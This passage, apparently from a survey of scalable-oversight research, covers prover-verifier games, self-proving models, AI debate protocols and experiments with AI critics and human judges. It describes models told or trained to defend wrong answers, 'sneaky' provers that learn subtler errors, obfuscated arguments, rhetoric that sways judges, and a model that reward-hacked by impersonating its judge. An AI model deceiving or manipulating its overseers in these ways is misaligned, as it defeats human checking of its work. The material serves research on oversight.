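The available experiments used AI models in place of people. A related study, *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026), tested a method called *prover-verifier deliberation*. One model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims that can be checked separately. Another model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The first model may defend its answer or change it. The system reports an answer as reliable if the second model accepts it and the first model never changed it.

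The September paper draws on the same experiments. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

| Questions | Adviser and verifier | Share accepted unchanged | Correct if accepted unchanged | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
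| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign of a correct answer for the Claude and GPT pairs. The Gemini pair's accepted answers were just as accurate, but most of its other answers were also correct, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance. On the harder test, the answers that Haiku accepted were slightly *less* accurate than the rest, though this difference could also be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Even the strongest pair accepted 37% of the wrong initial answers on that test.

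The results for the same pair also varied between runs. In the May study's main comparison, Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers to the GPQA questions, and 84% of those were correct. A simpler method, in which Sonnet answered each question eight times and the system kept only unanimous answers, did better. It kept answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those were correct, but it needed eight model calls per question instead of about three.

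The two methods catch different mistakes. In one comparison, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and the questioning procedure rejected 8 of those 12 answers. Both methods accepted an answer on 107 questions, and 96% of those answers were correct. Using both therefore gives more reliable answers than the questioning procedure alone, but only for about half of the questions.

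In these experiments, the adviser defended the answer it believed was best. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions, and Haiku accepted 12 of them (6%). When they added that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that chance could explain.

Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (7 of 47, or 15%) than of its deliberately wrong answers. This is likely because the honest mistakes were mostly on hard questions, where Haiku was also weaker, while the deliberately wrong answers covered the whole test. An honest adviser's mistakes can therefore be harder to catch than crude attempts to deceive. A model trained specifically to fool Haiku might succeed much more often than one that was only told to deceive.

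None of these acceptance rates is a value of δ, because Haiku chose its own questions and accepted an answer when it was satisfied, without random checks or a threshold. The experiments show that a model's questions can sometimes separate good answers from bad ones, but they give no guarantee against a dishonest adviser and no information about human reviewers.

### Training a model to prove its answers

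So far the reviewer has questioned a finished model, but developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to check. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model *self-proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces a fixed verifier of this. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it rarely accepts a wrong answer, no matter which model gives it.

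Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30 it is 6, and the model can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3:

(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the model wrongly answered 3, no pair would satisfy the equation, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. This proof takes only one message, but Amit and colleagues' definition also covers verifiers that ask questions over many rounds.

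They trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000, using two basic methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates examples of proofs that the verifier accepted. A variant also shows the model intermediate steps of the calculation that leads to the proof. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs and is trained to make the accepted ones more likely. This second method needs no examples, but it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

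| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A user cannot tell from an average accuracy of 99.8% which answers are wrong, although that figure sounds better than 96.0%. A user who accepts only proven answers never accepts a wrong divisor, even from a model trained to deceive, but also rejects correct answers that lack a valid proof. These made up 38% of all answers after plain transcript learning and less than 3% with the intermediate steps.

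The method needs a verifier for each kind of question, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each task. It also needs examples of proofs, which can be hard to find. Trainers can sometimes start from the answer, for example by multiplying prime numbers to create a factoring problem. But a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to the problem generator and do worse on problems from other sources.

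According to Amit and colleagues, developers have since widely adopted a version of verifier feedback called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. This training can make a model more accurate without giving users anything to check. Users get the guarantee only if the model supplies a proof with each answer and they run the verifier on it.

### Training a model against a verifier that can be fooled

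For most questions, nobody can write a verifier with a proven guarantee. In 2021, Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse proposed *prover-verifier games*, in which the verifier is also a trained model. They proved that the rules of the game determine whether its stable outcomes are desirable, and got promising results on toy problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI later tried a version of the game on grade-school mathematics problems, using models from the GPT-4 family (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

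One large model played two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that a much smaller verifier rated convincing, and as the "sneaky" prover, for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier rated convincing. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions, to make it harder to fool, and repeated the process. They could tell which solutions were wrong because they knew the correct answer to every problem.

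The roles make a difference. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. In each round, they could continue training it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Drexler warned of this danger in advisers that benefit when people accept their advice.

To find out whether people could follow the solutions, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. A model trained only to get correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the researchers trained a model with the game instead, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model, but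 fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions stayed hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

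The training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler with each round, and the contractors became worse at spotting them, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer would need to keep the sneaky version away from users, but could use its solutions to train reviewers.

A trained verifier gives much weaker assurance than the verifier for common divisors. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers, and later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but they could not test every possible prover. The method also depends on problems with known answers. The researchers hoped that a model trained on such problems would remain easy to check on problems without known answers, but did not test this.

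One proposed way to avoid the legibility tax is to let one model solve the problem and train another to rewrite its solution for the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this with a "translator" that makes a fixed model's solutions easier to check. The solutions appeared easier to follow, and the system stayed as accurate as before, but the paper leaves precise measurements with human readers to later work.

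The translator may give an argument that the original model never used. This would matter to someone who wants to know how the model thinks, but not necessarily to an engineer who only wants to know whether the answer is correct, as long as they can check every step of the new argument.

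## Proof protocols for tasks that depend on human judgment

Suppose the electricity company's adviser drafts a 1,000-clause contract for new transformers and claims that the company can safely accept every clause. No program can check this claim, because what a clause means depends on how a lawyer, or in the worst case a court, would read it. Even the punctuation matters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. But the company's lawyer has time to study only ten clauses.

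Theorists describe such a review as a program that uses a person's answers at certain steps. In the program for the contract, the lawyer answers a question about each clause in turn, and the program accepts the contract if every answer is yes. Each question is a *human-judgment query*. The program treats the answer as correct and has no access to the reasoning behind it. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an *oracle*. The aim is to determine the program's output while asking the lawyer far fewer than 1,000 questions.

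Under Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs, a verifier can check a computation by questioning one prover. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the theorem is false once the computation may include queries to human judgment. The verifier in Shamir's proof first rewrites the computation as algebra, so that a single false step makes most random tests fail. That requires a complete definition of every step, and nobody has one for a lawyer's judgment.

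If clause 614 is the only bad clause in the contract, the lawyer can find this out only by judging that clause. The verdicts on the other clauses have no bearing on it, and the adviser can defend a bad clause as fluently as a good one. If the lawyer picks ten clauses at random to judge, the chance of including the bad one is 1%.

### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes adding an opponent, a second AI system that wins whenever the adviser loses. In the contract example, the opponent names a clause it claims is bad, and the lawyer reads only that clause. The opponent wins if the clause is bad, and otherwise the adviser wins.

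Some false claims have no single clause that refutes them. Suppose the adviser claims that exactly two of eight clauses expose the company to unlimited liability, when in fact clauses 2, 5 and 7 all do. If the opponent points to clause 7, the adviser can reply that clause 7 is one of the two. The debate therefore has to narrow the dispute. In each round, the adviser splits its last disputed number between two halves of the clauses, and the opponent chooses the half to dispute next:

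| Round | Adviser's numbers | True numbers | Opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in clauses 1–4, 1 in clauses 5–8 | 1 and 2 | Clauses 5–8 |
| 2 | 1 in clauses 5–6, 0 in clauses 7–8 | 1 and 1 | Clauses 7–8 |
| 3 | 0 in clause 7, 0 in clause 8 | 1 and 0 | Clause 7 |

The numbers for the two halves must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one of them is false too. The lawyer checks the additions, reads clause 7 and rules against the adviser. If the adviser had given true numbers throughout, the lawyer would have confirmed the number for whichever clause the dispute ended on. A contract with 1,024 clauses would take ten rounds but still need only one human judgment. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

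"AI safety via debate" also shows which questions a debate can settle if both sides play perfectly. A judge alone can answer questions that are easy to compute. With one AI that supplies a certificate, the judge can answer questions in NP. With an opponent who may reply, the judge can answer questions of the form "is there a plan *x* such that no objection *y* defeats it?", and each further exchange adds another layer of replies. If the number of exchanges may grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. Theorists call this class of questions PSPACE and write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

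Shamir's theorem covers the same class with only one prover. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the debate result, unlike Shamir's theorem, still holds when the computation includes human-judgment queries. In a debate, the judge needs only an answer to the last question in dispute, not a formula for human judgment.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a calculation with *s* elementary steps. One side writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads only the pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs, a total of log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a calculation with about a million steps, this is 23 bits.

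These results assume that both AI systems have unlimited computing power. They depend on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. An honest opponent with unlimited computing power can always find the false half, but a real AI system may not be able to.

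### Debaters with limited computing power

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, requires much less work from the honest side: little more than solving the problem openly would take. The honest side can still win against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. In outline, one AI writes out its whole argument step by step, and the other points to a false step. Both predict how a person would judge each step, but a real person judges only the disputed one, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

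The protocol can also be used to train AI systems, with the verdict as the reward. The developers envisage using the trained systems without a human judge. Users would trust the adviser's answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw. A company about to sign a contract could still ask its lawyer to settle any dispute between the adviser and the opponent.

The drawback is that someone has to write out the full argument in enough detail for a person with unlimited patience to check it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and answer every plausible criticism in advance. A debate that narrows the dispute, as in the table above, needs details only for the part being challenged.

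### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Narrowing can fail when a dishonest adviser breaks a false claim into parts so that one part must be false, but neither side can work out which. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose the adviser claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so both AI systems know the claim is false. The adviser divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but to find it, the opponent would have to find one of the primes, which is practically impossible.

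The opponent can guess, but it will be right only one time in ten, and it has to guess again in each of about 1,000 rounds before the debate reaches a single number. The adviser is therefore almost certain to win with a claim that both sides know to be false.

In this example the judge could run the prime test and ignore the debate, but most arguments have no such test. The judge also cannot just believe an opponent who says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say this about any long argument, including a correct one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may arrive at it without anyone designing it.

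### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, which first appeared in June 2025, no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The adviser answers a yes-or-no question, and the opponent states a probability that the answer is yes. The adviser gets a small starting reward that depends on how far the two agree.
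2. The adviser says whether the opponent's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The opponent gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the claim.
4. The adviser gains *s* × (new probability − old probability), where *s* is 1 if it said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The opponent loses the same amount.
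5. The adviser chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim. The verdict, 1 for true or 0 for false, takes the place of the new probability.

An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, with neither side knowing which. The opponent gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. The adviser picks one and says its probability is too low, and a person judges whether the subclaim is true. Nine times in ten it is true and the adviser gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the adviser loses 0.9. On average the adviser gains nothing, whereas in the older kind of debate it would have won nine times out of ten.

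The same rule makes some correct arguments hard to defend. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and a dishonest opponent claims that one is false. The opponent can again give each a 90% probability of being true, and the adviser gains only 0.1 by exposing the error, even though the opponent was completely wrong about the overall claim. With 1,000 subclaims, the gain would be only 0.001. To win reliably, an honest adviser needs an argument that doesn't depend so heavily on every subclaim.

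Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this precisely. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

If all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10. A majority can be much more stable. Suppose the adviser claims that most of 99 published studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50.

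An honest adviser is guaranteed a minimum average reward if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim it raises. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an opponent who lies early loses more when the lie is exposed than it gained before. For any dishonest adviser, some opponent can keep the adviser's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable and full of unanswerable subclaims. The principal may therefore miss some correct advice when an argument is unstable, but the instability doesn't help a dishonest adviser.

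This opponent needs more computing power than the adviser. The proven limit on the extra power includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the adviser has to use only a few subclaims in each step.

The proof shows that a suitable opponent exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers and cannot be run in practice. Developers would have to find the opponent by training, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the adviser. Their guarantee is also an average over many questions, which is useful for training but less so for a company deciding whether to sign a particular contract. The main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in July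 2026.

### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a guarantee for each individual question. In its protocol, the adviser breaks its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The opponent then calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to errors. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the adviser loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

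If the adviser says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug but most don't, picking one of the 66 at random will turn up a false statement at least 26% of the time. The opponent has to understand how the subclaims combine but doesn't need to know which are false, so obfuscation gives the adviser no advantage.

A single debate over *d* levels of subclaims exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Suppose ρ is at most 4 and an argument has three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim and therefore 970,299 claims at the bottom. One debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64, and 293 independent debates catch it with probability 99%. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so the company needs 293 judgments.

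Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking for answers. The opponent and the judge must together examine on the order of ρ^*d* of the bottom claims. For a contract in which all 1,000 clauses must be acceptable, ρ is 1,000, so random choice saves no work. An AI opponent can still read all 1,000 clauses itself, predict the lawyer's verdict on each, and show the lawyer only the worst, but the check then depends on how accurate those predictions are.

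### One adviser and spot checks

All these debates need an honest opponent with an incentive to win. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can always provide one, and ask how much a person can verify by questioning a single adviser instead.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) had proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no general method is possible, because no short proof system can cover every computation that consults a *random oracle*. A random oracle gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question comes up again. As Chen and colleagues explain, the idea is that if a computation asks many questions and its result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer, because no answer gives any information about the others.

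Human judgments follow patterns, and a lawyer who rejects one clause may well reject a similar one. A protocol could use these patterns if someone could describe them reliably. The impossibility result rules out a method that works for every source of answers, so a single-adviser protocol has to assume something about either the judgments or how the conclusion depends on them.

Chen and colleagues mainly take the second course. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when any share of the answers up to ε is wrong. Their simplest protocol for this case has four steps:

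1. The adviser carries out the whole computation and records every question together with the answer it expects a person to give.
2. It sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the record. After that, it cannot change an entry without the change showing.
3. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. A cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 lets the verifier check this without reading the record.
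4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The adviser reveals them, and a person answers the same questions. The verifier accepts only if every answer matches.

If at most a share ε of the recorded answers is wrong, the result is still correct. If more are wrong, the random sample misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always below 14%. For an ε of 5%, the person answers 40 questions. Answering 90 would reduce the probability of missing all the errors to 1%. These numbers are the same whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a million.

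The guarantee assumes that the adviser cannot break the cryptography. This assumption deserves some caution if the adviser is more capable than the people who designed the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against an adviser with unlimited computing power, but they require longer conversations. Cryptography is only useful when the questions arise during a long computation. A lawyer who already has the text of a contract can pick clauses at random without cryptography.

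Another protocol from Chen and colleagues needs only one query, because it assumes that the source of answers follows an algebraic formula of limited complexity. Two different formulas of this kind give the same answer at very few points, so checking one random point almost always exposes a lie. They suggest using the protocol for databases. It would not work with a lawyer as the source, because the random point would usually not correspond to a question that anyone could put into words.

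The protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | What the AI systems must be like | What the argument must be like | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Two, and the honest one can find any false step | No special form | One |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two, and the honest one can work through the full argument | Written out in full | A small fixed number |
| Prover-estimator debate | Two, and the opponent has more computing power and adapts to the adviser | Stable, with subclaims the adviser can answer | One per debate, with about ρ^*d* debates for a useful training signal |
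| Debate with random choice | Two, and the opponent understands how the subclaims combine | Stable | One per debate, with a multiple of ρ^*d* debates |
| Spot checks | One that cannot break the cryptography | Robust, with fixed rules for combining the answers | About 2/ε |

All five assume that the final human answer is correct, unlike the method for fallible reviewers in the previous section. If lawyers share a misconception about transformer contracts, no number of debates or spot checks will reveal it.

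### Which advice survives a few wrong judgments

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes can overturn means little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability in the same way. The argument is convincing for advice that weighs a lot of evidence. If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, 16 of them can be misjudged without changing the majority, so ε is about 16% and the protocol needs only 13 human answers. But someone other than the adviser should choose the studies, because an adviser that picks them can get the majority it wants.

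In the contract, however, one bad clause can ruin the company, so a single wrong judgment in 1,000 can change the correct answer. ε would therefore have to be below 0.1%, and the lawyer would have to answer more than 2,000 questions about 1,000 clauses. As with the single conflict in the conference schedule, spot checks would take more work than checking everything. Any plan with a single fatal flaw has the same problem.

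Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This protects against an individual lawyer's slips, but it does not make the contract robust. If three lawyers judge every clause, the adviser can hide a bad clause by falsifying only two of the 3,000 recorded answers. That is a smaller share than the one in 1,000 with a single lawyer, so more spot checks would be needed. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how far redundancy can help.

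Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most problems fall into two groups. The first is mathematical claims, which depend on every step but which a proof assistant such as Lean can check. The second is scientific claims, which depend on noisy evidence and tend to be stable. The contract belongs to neither group, because it depends on every clause and only a person can judge the clauses. To check it as it stands, the company needs an opponent that can find the bad clause, or a lawyer who reads everything.

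The company can also ask for a contract that is easier to check. Suppose the adviser adds a clause that caps the company's total losses under the contract, regardless of the other clauses. The lawyer carefully studies that clause and anything that could override it, then reads 90 of the other clauses at random. If more than 5% of the others are bad, the sample will include at least one bad clause 99% of the time. A few bad clauses may still get through, but they can't ruin the company as long as the cap holds.

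## Experiments with a second AI as critic or opponent

The debate protocols end with one small question to a human judge and rely on the answer being correct, but judges in experiments are often wrong. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Many early experiments used questions about a long story. The debaters could read and quote the story, while the judge had to choose between two answers without reading it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let skilled human debaters argue until the judge chose to stop, and judges did better than with consultancy. Judges who chose the wrong answer had often stopped too early, for example after one round or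 just after changing their minds.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the same advantage when the debaters were AI models. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgments (17%) across debate and consultancy. Most wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, often quoting the wrong passages.

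A lawyer with a 1,000-clause contract and no time to read it is in much the same position as these judges. But debaters who quote from a hidden text supply missing facts, which may be easier than helping a judge who has all the facts but cannot see what follows from them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also gave AI judges mathematics, coding and logic tasks with nothing hidden, and found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

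They examined 12 debates about logic problems in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but in these debates the honest side often lost even after refuting the lie.

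These experiments tested fairly simple kinds of debate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that the 2024 studies did not use newer protocols such as prover-estimator debate.

### People judging claims outside their field

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about ten areas of science and technology that few of them knew well. In one case, the judge had to decide whether the US government in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or had funded research into such flights and given up.

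Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with at most 100 words a turn. Each judge chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. In the consultancy version, one copy defended either the true or the false statement while the judge asked it questions. About half of all the judges began with a false belief about the whole topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft exist.

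| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 judges) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, then 68 |
| Debate, then a related question (89 judges) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53, then 57 |
| Consultancy (80 judges) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, then 73 |
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence (same groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Debate moved 19 of the 92 judges from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 in the other direction. The consultant changed more minds, but 16 judges moved to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised judges' confidence the most without making them more accurate, so questioning a single persuasive adviser may make someone more confident without good reason.

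An accuracy of 57.6% is far too low to act on, because a company that followed such verdicts would choose the wrong one of two options about 42 times in 100. With 92 judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 47% and 67%, so it might be no better than chance. A majority vote of about 230 judges would be right 99% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, but people often share misconceptions, which a larger vote cannot correct.

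Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Most of the rise in accuracy to 65.3% came from the debate itself, and none came from discussion among the judges. Single judges from a largely overlapping pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, so the vote added perhaps four percentage points.

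A company could instead act only when the judge is confident. But judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right just 75% of the time, and only 28% of judgments were that confident.

AI judges gained less from the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that chance could explain. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them. Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. The questions were also simpler than most that a company would need an expert adviser to answer, and no specialist had verified the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote.

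### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an AI judge benefits from a second AI. In their version of debate, a *proposer* solves a problem and argues for its solution. A *critic* says whether it agrees, and why. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a view it thinks is false. The consultancy version leaves out the critic.

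They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself:

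| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, then debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | None | 82%, 31% |
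| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | None | 67%, 53% |

For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairings they were about equally good, so the critic had nothing to add. The judge also had to check the criticism, for example by working through an input on which the critic said a program failed, rather than merely noting that the critic disagreed. The two judges that gained nothing did much less of their own checking once they had a critic's arguments to summarise.

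All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the pairings where debate failed. This is relevant to the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth over whether checking is easier than doing. Even where checking is easier, a critic helps a judge only if it checks better than the judge does.

Where debate worked, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not have this benefit.

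Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. One answer and one independent criticism may therefore be enough for a single decision.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Neither condition was met in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so capability might explain part of the difference.

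The electricity company could test both conditions before relying on a critic. It could give old patches with known faults to the critic and to the company's engineers, then check whether the critic finds more of those faults than the engineers do alone. It could also check whether the engineers run the simulations that would confirm or refute each criticism.

People can benefit from AI critics too. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Elasky and colleagues summarise this research as showing that such critiques help people find flaws, but that the critics also invent some. An invented fault wastes little time if the critic is specific. An engineer who reads that the patch overloads line 12 when line 40 fails can simulate that failure and dismiss the complaint in minutes. If the critic writes only that the design looks fragile,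 the engineer can only trust the complaint or ignore it.

### Arguments that exploit the judge

A debater can also win by appealing to a judge's weaknesses, a problem called *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

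*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rhetoric can change a judge's verdict. Each of 369 human judges read a debate about a detective story, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, an AI had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, to use more jargon, to contain logical fallacies, or to make the judge rely too heavily on the first information given.

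The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward one side (plausible range about 3 to 14), whether that side was accusing the right person or the wrong one. All four techniques had similar estimated effects, but the experiment was too small to confirm any of them separately. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary long-windedness may matter less. But a debater trained to win also keeps whatever sways its judge, and it can make far more attempts.

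Debate organisers can remove some biases by changing the rules. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second. If both debaters write at the same time, the organisers can show the judge their arguments in either order and see whether the verdict changes. The study also found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which gives some support to the idea that honesty has an advantage. But a different AI judge, which compared single arguments side by side, preferred those that models had written against their own beliefs.

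Other errors are harder to remove but may do less harm in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge's random errors should average out over training, leaving only systematic errors to worry about. This is reasonable when an AI learns from many thousands of verdicts, but a company deciding on one patch gets only one verdict, and a random error could make it wrong.

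### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether adding an opponent keeps a judge useful while an AI is trained to win the judge's approval. They trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, without an opponent, the model was rewarded when the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

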